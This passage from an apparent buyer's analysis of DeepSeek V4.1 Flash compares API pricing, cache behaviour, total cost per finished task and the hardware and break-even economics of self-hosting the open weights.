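The other option is a host that puts the date in the model name. EvoLink offers "deepseek-v4.1-flash-1017" alongside an undated name, and DigitalOcean's *How to Use Server-Side Tools* uses a dated name for V4 Pro. A buyer should ask which version the undated name refers to and how long the host will keep the dated one. Limits can also differ between hosts. Merge's documentation page, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lists a maximum output of 64,000 tokens at Telnyx and 384,000 at DeepSeek and several other hosts.

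A company that pins the launch version, however, gives up the October gains. Automatic updates may well be better for a coding assistant whose work engineers review anyway. The case for pinning is stronger for a process that the company has had to validate, such as one that extracts figures for its accounts.

### The November search and file features

On 13 November, DeepSeek added several features from its chat app to the API. With deepseek-flash, a program can now have the model search the web, read links and answer questions about PDFs and Office files, in all three request formats. DeepSeek runs the searches, extracts the text and adds it to the conversation. Until then, the Responses format offered web search only with V4 Pro and didn't accept files.

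These features save a company a good deal of work, and search helps with factual questions, one of the model's main weaknesses. But the search engine and file reader are DeepSeek services, not part of the downloadable weights. A company that builds on them will lose them if it later moves the model to its own servers or another host.

The program itself would need changes as well. DeepSeek's web tools have their own names, deepseek_web_search and deepseek_read_url. In Chat Completions, they add records of each search to the response, and the program has to return those records unchanged with the next request. In the Messages format, they can't run alongside other server tools. DigitalOcean defines its own search tools, so even moving between two hosts that both offer search would mean rewriting this part of the program.

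A company can connect a search service as an ordinary tool that its own software runs. The service could even be DeepSeek's, which is available as a separate API. Connecting search this way takes more work at the start, but the company can later replace either the model or the search engine without changing the other. For a short pilot, the built-in tools are fine, as long as the company records which results depended on them.

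### Compatibility checks

A developer can do most of these checks in a day or two, with the company's own software and real requests.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Look up which model the first day's requests were billed as | Claude Code requests for Opus that went to V4 Pro |
| Ask a follow-up question that makes sense only with the previous answer | Lost conversation history in the Responses format |
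| Run an agent through a long task with reasoning on and many tool calls | Error 400 because the harness drops the model's reasoning |
| Make a tool fail on purpose | A model that takes an error for an empty result |
| Send the hardest prompts with the normal output limit, and log the stop reasons | Empty answers because reasoning used up the limit |
| Request JSON several hundred times and check every field | Blank answers, missing fields and invented ones |
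| Send a scanned page and ask about the smallest print | Details lost when DeepSeek shrinks the image |
| Run the same tasks on the API and on the company's own servers, both at effort 75 | Wrong prompt encoding, a missing tool parser or mismatched effort labels |
| Repeat a fixed set of tasks every week and whenever the system fingerprint changes | New weights behind the same name |

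## From the price list to the cost of a finished task

DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash are $0.003 per million tokens of cached input, $0.15 for other input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are double. DeepSeek set these prices at the launch on 10 September and kept them when it moved the API to Flash-1017. The corresponding off-peak prices in yuan are ¥0.02, ¥1 and ¥4, according to TechNode.

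Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. They make up 35 of the week's 168 hours and match the working day in Beijing. Yotta Labs points out that most daytime work in the United States falls off-peak. European working hours overlap more with the peak. In Frankfurt, the second window lasts from 7 to 11 a.m. in winter, and a nightly job that starts at 3 a.m. is also charged double.

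The table gives each price in dollars per million tokens, with its date. The GPT-6 Luna prices come from OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, and the V4 Pro prices come from DeepSeek's price page. Franzen collected the others from the makers' price pages on the day V4.1 Flash came out. A dash means Franzen gave no cached price.

| Model | Cached input | Other input | Output | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
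| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 10 September |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 10 September |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 12 October |
| Muse Spark, contributor tier | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 September |
| MiMo-V2.5 Flash | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10 September |
| MiniMax-M3 | – | 0.30 | 1.20 | 10 September |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | – | 0.75 | 3.75 | 10 September |
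| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | 8 September |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 1.40 | 4.40 | 10 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10 September |

Meta's standard tier for Muse Spark costs $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. "Contributors" pay much less, so a buyer should find out what Meta asks of them in return. Other hosts of V4.1 Flash set their own prices, and some charge much more than DeepSeek for cached input.

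OpenAI also charges for writing to the cache. For GPT-5.6 and later models, new input that the service stores costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, or 2.5 times if the customer wants it kept for at least 12 hours instead of 30 minutes. These rates replace the normal one, so stored input for Luna costs $0.125 or $0.25 per million tokens. DeepSeek stores input automatically and has no separate charge for it.

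The November version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Luna at $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output under Flex, a half-price service with slower processing. Both prices are half of October's standard rates, so the standard rates had evidently not changed.

### How long the prices last

DeepSeek has both raised and cut its prices this year. In the summer, V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. In August, DeepSeek introduced peak pricing and raised V4 Flash to $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak, and to twice that at peak. Less than four weeks later, it cut prices with V4.1 Flash.

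The Next Web reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the September cut was as much as 32%. That figure is correct for uncached input, but the price of cached input fell by 57% and the price of output by only 9%. Output still costs more than twice as much off-peak as it did before August, and over four times as much at peak.

DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices and advises customers to check them regularly. A company that budgets for a full year should therefore test whether the project would still make sense if the price doubled. Customers pay from a prepaid balance, which limits how much a runaway agent can spend.

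### One task at these prices

Take an agent task that reads 2 million tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 30,000. That is close to the 20-step agent described at the start, where 93% of the input was repeated. The off-peak cost is

1.9 × $0.003 + 0.1 × $0.15 + 0.03 × $0.60 = $0.0387.

At peak, the task costs $0.077. The next table shows the cost of the same task on other models, and the cost if only half of the input comes from the cache.

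| Model | 95% cached | 50% cached |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.039 | $0.171 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.077 | $0.342 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no cache writes | $0.044 | $0.125 |
| GPT-6 Luna, all new input written to cache | $0.047 | $0.150 |
| V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.167 | $0.741 |
| Claude Opus 5, no cache writes | $2.20 | $6.25 |

With 95% of the input cached, V4.1 Flash is slightly cheaper than Luna off-peak. With 50%, it is dearer. If h is the cached share, from 0 to 1, the cost of this task is

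V4.1 Flash, off-peak: $0.318 − $0.294h

GPT-6 Luna, no cache writes: $0.215 − $0.180h.

DeepSeek and Luna cost the same when the cached share, h, is 0.90. If OpenAI charges the cache-writing rate for all new input, they cost the same at h = 0.83. At peak rates, Luna is cheaper for this task at any cached share. For an agent that runs evenly around the clock, the task would cost an average of $0.047 on DeepSeek, about the same as on Luna with cache writes.

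These figures use the same number of tokens for both models, though actual usage will probably differ. They also exclude tool charges. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, so each search adds one cent, equal to nearly a quarter of the Luna bill, plus the cost of reading the results. DeepSeek also charges for search, and a buyer should include those charges too.

Cached tokens make up 95% of this task's input but only 15% of its off-peak bill at DeepSeek's new prices. Output accounts for 47% of the bill and uncached input for the rest. DeepSeek wrote in its launch notice, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that cache-hit charges "often account for a large share of agent costs", but that is no longer true for a task like this one. Further cuts to the cached price would save little, while halving the agent's output would reduce the bill by almost a quarter.

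### Very long prompts and work that can wait

DeepSeek's cost advantage is greatest when an agent rereads a very long text many times. In Franzen's example, an agent reads a 500,000-token text from the cache 100 times. The cached reads cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak, compared with $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 on Kimi K3. Franzen leaves out the cost of new input and output, so this is DeepSeek's best case.

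Franzen's example would cost $0.50 on Luna at the ordinary cached rate, but OpenAI's October prices included a surcharge for long prompts. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists double the input and cache rates and 1.5 times the output rate for any request above 272,000 tokens. Luna's long-context rates rose by the same factors, which would bring Franzen's example to $1.00. If every request in the 2-million-token task were that long, the task would cost $0.081 on Luna, more than on V4.1 Flash at peak. OpenAI's November tables show only one set of rates, so a buyer with very long prompts should check whether the surcharge still applies.

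For work that can wait, the fair comparison is between DeepSeek's off-peak rates and OpenAI's discounts for slower service. In November, OpenAI offered 30% off Luna for background requests completed within two hours and 40% off for those completed within eight. With either discount, the example task would cost about $0.03, less than at DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

An agent can seldom use these discounts, because it needs each answer before it can send the next request. If each request can take up to two hours, twenty steps could take 40 hours. The discounts suit jobs with a single request, such as summarising a report. Summarising a thousand reports of 20,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of output per report, costs $3.60 on V4.1 Flash off-peak. On Luna it costs $2.50 to $3.00 at standard rates and $1.50 to $1.80 with the eight-hour discount. V4.1 Flash has no price advantage here because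 there is nothing to cache.

### What breaks a cache hit

A cache hit requires an identical opening, so the service can reuse stored results only up to the point where a request first differs from an earlier one. If a program puts the current time in the first line of its instructions, everything after that line counts as new, even if the next 100,000 tokens are unchanged.

The rules in DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide that predates V4.1 Flash, are a little stricter than that. DeepSeek stores text in units, and a request has to match a whole unit to use the cache. It saves one unit at the end of the user's input, another at the end of the model's answer and, for long texts, more at fixed intervals. An ordinary conversation works well under these rules because each request contains the whole of the previous one and adds to the end.

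Caching saves less when separate requests ask different questions about one document. The first question is stored with the document as one unit. The second request doesn't match that unit, so it can miss the cache too. DeepSeek then detects the opening that the two requests share and stores it separately, so the third request gets the discount. The units stored at fixed intervals may reduce this problem for long documents, but in the guide, the first two requests are charged at full price.

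Timing also affects the cost, because DeepSeek needs a few seconds to build the cache. Suppose a company has 100 questions about a 200,000-token contract. If it sends them all at once and every request misses the cache, the input costs $3.00 off-peak. If it sends two questions first, waits a few seconds and then sends the other 98, the input costs about $0.12.

Agents can also lose the cache because of how their harness manages the conversation. When a harness replaces old messages with a summary to save space, the text changes near the beginning and the model has to process nearly everything again. Adding a tool halfway through can have the same effect, since tool definitions usually come first. The faulty Claude Code release that imec tested took only 30% of its input from the cache. At that rate, the example task would cost $0.23 on V4.1 Flash, six times what it costs when 95% of the input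 comes from the cache.

DeepSeek doesn't guarantee cache hits even when the text matches, but it reports the hits and misses for each request in two fields, `prompt_cache_hit_tokens` and `prompt_cache_miss_tokens`. A company should log both from the first day, because a drop in the cached share from 95% to 94% adds about 8% to the cost of the example task.

OpenAI's cache also needs checking. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna missed the cache whenever the last message changed, although two older models handled the same requests correctly. OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, and it may not affect GPT-6 Luna, which is a newer model. If it does, the example task would cost $0.265 instead of $0.044.

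### List prices against a real bill

Another thread on the same forum, *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, compares list prices with actual charges. A developer who wanted to move an application from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 Luna ran the same six-turn conversation five times on each model. At the time, Luna's list prices were a third higher for both input and output tokens. Luna used 3% fewer input tokens and 29% fewer output tokens, yet each conversation cost $0.065 on Luna and $0.033 on GPT-5.4 mini. About 70% of Luna's input tokens were cache writes.

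The developer then checked 26 runs against OpenAI's billing records. The calculated cost was $1.879371 and the charge was $1.879372, so the developer had read the prices correctly. Two changes to the cache settings didn't help, and the developer began to suspect OpenAI's service.

The program rebuilt a growing record of the chat inside the instructions at the top of every request. In a test, all 15 later user messages hit the cache when the instructions were fixed, but none did when the changing record was at the top. After the developer moved the record to the end of the request and limited how much text the program retrieved, Luna's extra cost fell from 96% to 17%, less than the difference in list price. Its answers also scored higher in a blind review (4.80 against 4.28).

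These percentages come from one developer's application and an older model, so they won't carry over, but the cause will, because DeepSeek's cache also depends on an identical opening. In a separate test on GPT-5.4 mini, the same change raised the cached share from 50.5% to 75.1% and cut the cost by 37%. At DeepSeek's prices, the same rise would cut the cost of input by nearly half. A company could easily conclude from its first bill that V4.1 Flash is expensive, even though a few lines of its own code caused the high cost.

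### Measured cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost of running a benchmark task. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning)*, it adds up the charges for input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers in each test, then divides the total by the number of tasks. It weights the tests as it does in the Intelligence Index.

Its best-known result for a DeepSeek model is for V4 Flash. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported a cost of about 3 cents, against 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. These figures are almost certainly averages per task. The article described them as the cost of the full benchmark suite, which can't be right, because the launch version of V4.1 Flash generated 253 million tokens for the whole index, which would cost over $150 even off-peak.

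The 3-cent figure is not a reliable estimate for V4.1 Flash. On the index tasks, the launch version generated an average of 89,000 tokens, which cost $0.053 off-peak and $0.107 at peak, excluding input costs. If Flash-1017's 17% reduction in total output applies evenly across tasks, it generates about 74,000 tokens per task, which cost $0.044 off-peak and $0.089 at peak. Artificial Analysis ran both versions at maximum effort, and lower settings use far fewer tokens.

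The comparison with OpenAI has changed even more. At the end of July, Artificial Analysis found that V4 Flash cost about 60% less per task than GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one point higher on the index. It attributed much of the difference to DeepSeek's 98% discount on cached input, compared with 90% at most other companies. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that OpenAI had just cut GPT-5.6 Luna's prices by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output.

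At those July prices, the 2-million-token task would have cost $0.028 on V4 Flash, 70% less than the $0.094 on GPT-5.6 Luna. At the latest prices, V4.1 Flash is 12% cheaper off-peak than GPT-6 Luna but 76% more expensive at peak. OpenAI cut its price by more than half while DeepSeek raised its own, which probably helped push V4.1 Flash off Artificial Analysis's cost frontier by mid-November.

Artificial Analysis averages cost per task over all attempts, including failed ones, so a model that gives up early can look cheap. Aleinikov recommends comparing the cost per accepted result, including retries and tool charges.

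### The full cost

For a company, tokens are only one part of the spending. Over a month, the cost per finished task is

C = (A × (t + r) + F × f + K) / N,

where

- A is the number of tasks the company gives the model
- t is the average token and tool cost per task, including retries
- r is the cost of having someone review a result
- F is the number of tasks the model fails, and f the staff cost of dealing with each failure
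- K is the month's share of integration, evaluation, monitoring and security review
- N is the number of tasks finished acceptably, by the model or by the staff who take over.

A company that runs the open weights itself would replace the token charges in t with the cost of its hardware.

If staff time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute review of each result costs $1, and each task the model fails costs another $10 because a person needs ten minutes to finish it. Raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore saves an average of $0.10 per task, more than twice the off-peak token bill of $0.039.

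The next table applies the formula to 10,000 tasks a month. Apart from V4.1 Flash's token cost, all the figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Compared with V4.1 Flash, the second model costs ten times as much in tokens and succeeds on 85% of tasks instead of 80%.

| Monthly cost | V4.1 Flash, 80% success | Dearer model, 85% success |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $387 | $3,870 |
| Review | $10,000 | $10,000 |
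| Failures | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Integration, evaluation, monitoring and security | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $35,387 | $33,870 |
| Cost per finished task | $3.54 | $3.39 |

The model with the higher list price costs 15 cents less per finished task. Tokens make up about 1% of V4.1 Flash's total cost, so even a free model with the same success rate would barely reduce that total.

If review costs $1 per result and 20% of results fail, the company spends $5 on review for each failure it catches. That is worth paying if a failure that reaches a customer costs at least $5 more than one caught in review. If only 2% of results fail, catching each failure costs $50, and the company might check only a sample. A more reliable model can therefore save money on review as well as on failures.

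A cheap model has an advantage when tasks can be retried. If a program can check results automatically, for instance by running a test suite, it can let the model try again after a failure. With a 70% chance of success per attempt and at most three attempts, the model needs 1.39 attempts on average, which cost $0.054 in tokens. It would finish 97% of the tasks if the attempts were independent. They aren't, as with DeepSeek's repeated benchmark runs, so the true figure would be lower. But if a failed task costs $10, a third attempt is worth making even if it succeeds only once in 200 tries.

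Fixed costs matter most for small projects. Two days of a developer's time for the compatibility checks cost $960 at the same hourly rate, as much as the tokens for about 25,000 of the example tasks. The evaluation also has to be repeated when DeepSeek replaces the model behind its API name, because the old version is no longer available. Running 200 test tasks costs about $8 in tokens, but grading them costs $1,000 if a person spends five minutes on each.

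### When the token price decides

Suppose two models differ in token cost by d per task and in success rate by s, with s as a fraction. If staff finish whatever the model fails, the cheaper model is the better buy as long as

d > s × f.

Between V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, d is only half a cent in V4.1 Flash's favor, off-peak, with 95% of the input cached and no cache writes. A success rate one percentage point higher outweighs that saving if a failure costs more than 53 cents. For almost any office task, a company choosing between these two should therefore pick the one that does the work better, regardless of price.

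The same test favours V4.1 Flash against much more expensive models. The example task costs about $2.16 more on Claude Opus 5. If a failure costs $10, Opus 5 would have to succeed on 22 percentage points more of the tasks to justify the extra cost. In DeepSeek's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash-1017 trails Opus 5 by 9.5 points. With that gap and equal token counts, Opus 5 pays off only when a failure costs more than about $23. That is 23 minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, and a failure in legal or engineering work can easily take up more.

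Token price also matters more when nobody has to repair the failures. If the company in the monthly example drops the tasks that the model fails, V4.1 Flash costs $1.92 per finished task and the higher-priced model costs $2.22, so V4.1 Flash becomes the cheaper one instead. This might apply to a company that searches old documents for sales leads, since a missed lead creates no extra work for staff.

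High-volume work with little or no review is the clearest case. A model sorting a million product descriptions into categories, with reasoning turned off, might read 2,000 uncached tokens and write 100 for each. The job would cost $360 on V4.1 Flash off-peak or $720 at peak, $250 to $300 on Luna, and $230 on MiMo-V2.5 Flash. If all three models sort the descriptions equally well, the cheapest is the right choice. At a billion descriptions a year, the differences in cost reach six figures.

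Even then, the saving has to cover the cost of switching. In the example task with 50% of the input cached, Luna saves 2.1 to 4.6 cents per task, depending on cache writes. If moving to Luna costs $5,000 in staff time, the company needs 109,000 to 238,000 tasks to recover it. Raising the cached share to 95% on V4.1 Flash would save 13 cents per task off-peak, so fixing the prompt should come first.

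## Running the open weights on rented or owned hardware

A company that runs V4.1 Flash itself pays for GPUs by the hour, whether or not anyone is using them. This can cost less than DeepSeek's API, but only with heavy, steady traffic, because even one copy of the model needs several hundred gigabytes of GPU memory.

### Where the memory goes

The model uses only 16 billion parameters to write a token, but different tokens need different experts, and a busy server works on many requests together. If the router picked six of the 384 experts at random for each token, 128 tokens processed at once would use

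1 − (1 − 6/384)^128 ≈ 87%

of a layer's experts. Fetching them from slower memory each time would leave the GPUs waiting, so the server normally keeps them all loaded.

vLLM breaks down the 511 GB download in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes.

| Part of the model | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|
| Experts | 259.5 |
| Lookup tables (Engram) | 183.1 |
| Scaling factors | 21.9 |
| Attention and other shared layers | 6.9 |
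| Input and output vocabulary | 3.9 |

The lookup tables can be kept in the server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than GPU memory, because the model reads only a few rows for each token it writes. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, both support this. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) found that it made room for 36% more KV cache at about the same speed in a test on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The server needs around 200 GB of ordinary memory for the tables and, as Helix points out, a fast enough connection to the GPUs.

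### Configurations that work

The next table lists the smallest practical configurations. All come from vLLM's guide except the H100 configuration, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations*. AMD makes the MI models, and Nvidia makes the rest.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | GPUs | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 8 | Tight, especially with token drafting (explained below) |
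| H200 | 141 GB | 4 | Room for about 20 million tokens of KV cache |
| B200 or GB200 | 192 GB | 2 | |
| B300 or GB300 | 288 GB | 2 | |
| MI300X | 192 GB | 4 | Two GPUs fail |
| MI325X | 256 GB | 4 | Two GPUs work but leave little room for cache |
| MI355X | 288 GB | 2 | |
| GB300 in a desk-side workstation | 252 GB usable | 1 | 60 GiB of experts also go into ordinary memory |

In the two-GPU test on the MI300X, each GPU had to hold about 145 GiB of weights, even with the lookup tables moved. vLLM did not start because it calculated that −13.51 GiB was left for the cache. Changing the memory settings would have recovered only about 13 GiB. The model does run on two B200s, which have the same amount of memory, so a buyer can't use memory size alone to determine whether the model will run.

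Early estimates of the hardware needed were too high. In September, Yotta Labs estimated from the file size that the practical minimum was eight GPUs, though it expected to revise this once someone published a working configuration. Artificial Analysis has since run the model on four H200s, and on two B200s, B300s or MI355Xs. Generic calculators can overestimate by even more. Spheron's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash GPU Requirements* gives 1,664 GB, but this assumes 16 bits per parameter, whereas DeepSeek publishes most of the weights in four or eight bits.

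Long prompts need a separate memory check. When Artificial Analysis ran the model on four H200s with token drafting, the default context limit of a million tokens left no room for any cache, so the firm reduced the limit to 262,144. The test used launch-day software, and newer versions may do better. vLLM's figure of 20 million tokens also implies about 2,070 bytes of cache per token on each GPU, more than twice the 890 bytes in DeepSeek's technical report. The cache is still small, but a company shouldn't plan its capacity from DeepSeek's figure.

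### Software and versions

vLLM added the model in version 0.30.0, but its guide asks for 0.31.0 or later, which fixes a fault in moving the cache off the GPUs. The MI325X and MI355X need a nightly build, a test version that changes from day to day. SGLang had no release that supported the model at launch, so SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1* told users to install a preview image instead.

vLLM's guide recommends Flash-1017, but its hardware tests and measurements used the launch version. Artificial Analysis also tested the launch weights. Only the weights differ between the two versions, so memory use and speed per token should carry over. The number of tokens per task won't, because Flash-1017 writes shorter outputs.

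Starting a server can take more than an hour. vLLM allows an hour for the first load, and on the GB300 workstation the software spends 75 to 90 minutes tuning itself the first time it runs with new settings. Later starts take about seven minutes. A company that plans to switch its servers off at night should save the tuning results to disk.

### Measured throughput

The most detailed public measurements come from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its AgentX test replays long coding sessions in which an agent sends one request after another. *InferenceX* reports that more than 95% of the input comes from the cache.

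SemiAnalysis reports the results as a cost per million tokens. The September figures are from its *Agentic Inference Costs*, and the November figures are from a later version, *Agentic inference costs*. Speed is the rate at which each user receives output.

| GPU | Late September, 50 tokens per second | 11 November, 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $0.004 | $0.001 |
| GB300 | $0.006 | $0.001 |
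| MI355X | $0.006 | $0.003 |
| GB200 | $0.015 | – |

Costs fell sharply within weeks, even though users in the November test got their output twice as fast. The hardware was the same, so better software and settings probably explain most of the change, and throughput figures from September are already out of date.

These costs assume that a very large cloud company owns the GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost at $2.26 for a B300 and $1.50 for an MI355X. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives the throughput. For one B300 in November, that is

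($2.26 / $0.001) × 1,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 630,000 tokens per second.

SemiAnalysis rounds to a tenth of a cent, so the real figure could be between 420,000 and 1.3 million. The same calculation gives about 140,000 for an MI355X.

Almost all of these tokens are input that the server has already processed. If each request has 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, for example, output makes up about 0.5% of the total. A B300 would then generate roughly 3,100 output tokens per second and an MI355X about 700. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* also counts cached input in total throughput, so buyers should convert its headline figures the same way.

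Reaching these speeds takes many simultaneous users. vLLM's B300 configurations for this benchmark range from two GPUs serving 8 to 192 simulated clients up to 18 GPUs serving 3,584. Each token costs much more with few users. For V4 Pro on B300s, SemiAnalysis reports $0.009 per million tokens with about 230 concurrent sessions and $0.069 with about four, although each session gets much faster output when there are only four.

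vLLM's guide also includes results for a small installation, the workstation with one GB300. It writes 90.5 tokens per second for one user and about 420 in total for 16. That is 26 tokens per second for each of the 16 users, compared with 230 on DeepSeek's API. Keeping some of the experts in ordinary memory slows this machine down, so two full GPUs should do better.

### Simulated acceptance of drafted tokens

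Some of the benchmark runs took a shortcut, so their speeds rest on an assumption. V4.1 Flash includes a small extra network, DSpark, that predicts the next five tokens. The main model checks all five in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. When the predictions are good, the server generates several tokens in little more time than it needs for one.

How many guesses survive depends on the text. Repetitive code is easier to guess than an unusual legal argument. For the MI355X throughput runs that vLLM describes, the server didn't check the guesses at all. It simulated an average of 3.51 tokens per pass, whatever the text. If a company's own traffic averaged 2.5 and each pass took equally long, it would get

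2.5 / 3.51 ≈ 71%

of the simulated output speed. vLLM advises companies to measure acceptance on their own traffic before deciding how many GPUs they need. The Artificial Analysis configurations that use drafting check the guesses properly, so they are a better starting point for a trial.

Copying the MI355X benchmark command from vLLM's guide to a live server is risky. Unless the operator first sets EVAL_ONLY to true, the command simulates the acceptance of guessed tokens, so the server would send users unchecked guesses. Artificial Analysis found that a related option, which varies how many guesses the model checks, crashed vLLM on B300s and GB300s under heavy load.

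### The break-even point

If a company rents four GPUs at $3 each per hour, it spends $12 an hour. That would buy 20 million output tokens at DeepSeek's off-peak price, so the GPUs would have to generate about 5,600 tokens per second around the clock to match that price.

Current rental prices are mostly higher than $3. The next table uses the smallest configurations from above. Spheron's *Deploy DeepSeek V4-Flash on GPU Cloud* listed four H200s at $22.04 per hour on 12 November, and its page for V4.1 Flash lists eight B300s at $46.72, which would be $11.68 for two at the same rate. The B200 and MI355X prices are July averages across several clouds, from Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). The last column uses the earlier example task, which costs $0.0387 off-peak with 95% of its input cached.

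| Hardware | Rent per hour | Output tokens per second to break even | Example tasks per month to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs at $3 each | $12.00 | 5,600 | 226,000 |
| Four H200s | $22.04 | 10,200 | 416,000 |
| Two B200s | $15.60 | 7,200 | 294,000 |
| Two B300s | $11.68 | 5,400 | 220,000 |
| Two MI355Xs | $9.42 | 4,400 | 178,000 |

The company in the earlier monthly example ran 10,000 tasks and paid $387 for tokens. Two B300s would cost it about $8,500 a month, 22 times as much. For most companies, paying for tokens is cheaper than running the model themselves.

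The figures so far leave out staff, spare servers and idle time. With those included, the output a company needs while its servers are busy is

rate = (k × R + S) / (p × u),

where k is the number of servers, R the rent of each per hour, S the cost of staff per hour, p the API price per token and u the share of the week with traffic.

Adding a second $12 server in case the first fails raises the rental cost to $24 an hour. An engineer who spends ten hours a week on the servers at $60 an hour adds $3.57 for every hour of the week. With both additions, and with requests arriving only during 50 office hours a week (u = 0.30), the required rate rises from 5,600 to about 43,000 tokens per second. Renting the servers only during those 50 hours lowers it to about 17,000.

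At the InferenceX rates, and again assuming output is 0.5% of the total, four B300s would generate about 12,500 output tokens per second and four MI355Xs about 2,800. The B300s exceed the simple target of 5,600, and would still do so at their actual rental price, but they fall short of both fuller estimates. Output is far lower at lighter loads. The cloud company Lambda measured 1,222 to 1,469 tokens per second for V4 Flash, the smaller predecessor, on B200 hardware with 32 concurrent requests.

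Comparing output alone is unfair to self-hosting, however, because DeepSeek also charges for input. With 95% of the input cached, a request of the size assumed above would cost

(95,000 × $0.003 + 5,000 × $0.15 + 500 × $0.60) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.00134

off-peak, or about $0.013 per million tokens of all kinds. At the rents in the table, a fully loaded B300 would process a million tokens for about $0.0026 and an MI355X for about $0.0094. Both are cheaper than DeepSeek. But if the company keeps a spare B300 for every one in use and has traffic only 50 hours a week, the cost on B300s rises to $0.017 before staff. That is more than DeepSeek's off-peak price but less than its peak price of $0.027.

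Self-hosting can save money for a company with hundreds of agents running most of the day. Savings are less likely on older GPUs, with few users or with uneven traffic. The MI355X result is also uncertain because it relies on simulated acceptance and its margin over DeepSeek is small.

Buying the GPUs lowers the hourly cost. At SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $2.26 an hour, two B300s would break even at about 85,000 example tasks a month. A company buying two GPUs will pay more for each than a large cloud provider that buys thousands, so its break-even point is probably between 85,000 and 220,000 tasks. Buying also commits the company to the hardware for several years, while DeepSeek updated this model after five weeks. The GPUs can run other models, but the next one may need more than two.

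### Other companies that host the model

A company that wants to avoid DeepSeek's servers, for data protection, for instance, can use another host instead of renting GPUs. DeepInfra charges $0.30 per million tokens for uncached input and $1.20 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak rates. Cached input costs $0.06, which is 10 times DeepSeek's peak rate and 20 times its off-peak rate. DeepInfra's flex tier costs 0.8 times these prices, and its priority tier costs 1.5 times.

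The cached price makes DeepInfra expensive for agents but not for one-off requests.

| Job | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak | DeepInfra, standard | DeepInfra, flex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent task, 95% cached | $0.039 | $0.077 | $0.180 | $0.144 |
| Summaries of 1,000 reports, nothing cached | $3.60 | $7.20 | $7.20 | $5.76 |

Cached input makes up 63% of DeepInfra's standard bill for the agent task, so a buyer comparing hosts should look first at the cached price. The buyer should then run a trial to check how often the host applies the discount.

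Self-hosting is easier to justify for a company that can't use DeepSeek's API. Two rented B300s break even with DeepInfra's standard tier at about 47,000 example tasks a month, compared with 220,000 for DeepSeek's API. A large company that uses agents heavily could reach the lower figure.

Speed depends on how many customers a host puts on each GPU. A host might crowd its GPUs to save money. In SemiAnalysis's figures for V4 Pro, the cost per token is 87% lower with 230 sessions than with four. A low price can therefore mean slow replies, especially at busy times, so the buyer should measure speed during its own working hours. The contract should also specify where the servers are, because some services pass each request on to one of several hosts, which may be in different countries.

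### Why the same model can score differently

Hosts can run the same weights with different settings, and some settings affect the answers, most clearly reasoning effort. A host that uses vLLM's settings runs "high" at a lower effort than DeepSeek's API does, so it could score lower on hard tasks even though the model is the same.

Hosts may also change the number format of the weights. DeepSeek publishes the expert weights in MXFP4, a four-bit format, but one of Nvidia's configurations in Artificial Analysis's list uses NVFP4, a different four-bit format. Converting the weights can change their values slightly. A host can also set a lower context limit, as Artificial Analysis did in its tests, in which case the longest prompts won't fit.

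Another setting controls the approximate recomputation that DeepSeek uses for long inputs. It is off by default in SGLang, but vLLM now turns it on by default for AMD GPUs. LMSYS found that with one part of this recomputation, a server processed prompts 1.56 times as fast on eight H200s and 1.37 times as fast on four GB300s.

LMSYS also tested whether that part changes the results. On AIME 2026, the model got 453 of 480 answers right both with and without it. This is reassuring, but the problems are short, and the approximation matters most for long prompts and conversations that resume from the cache. With 480 answers, the test could also miss a difference of one or two percentage points.

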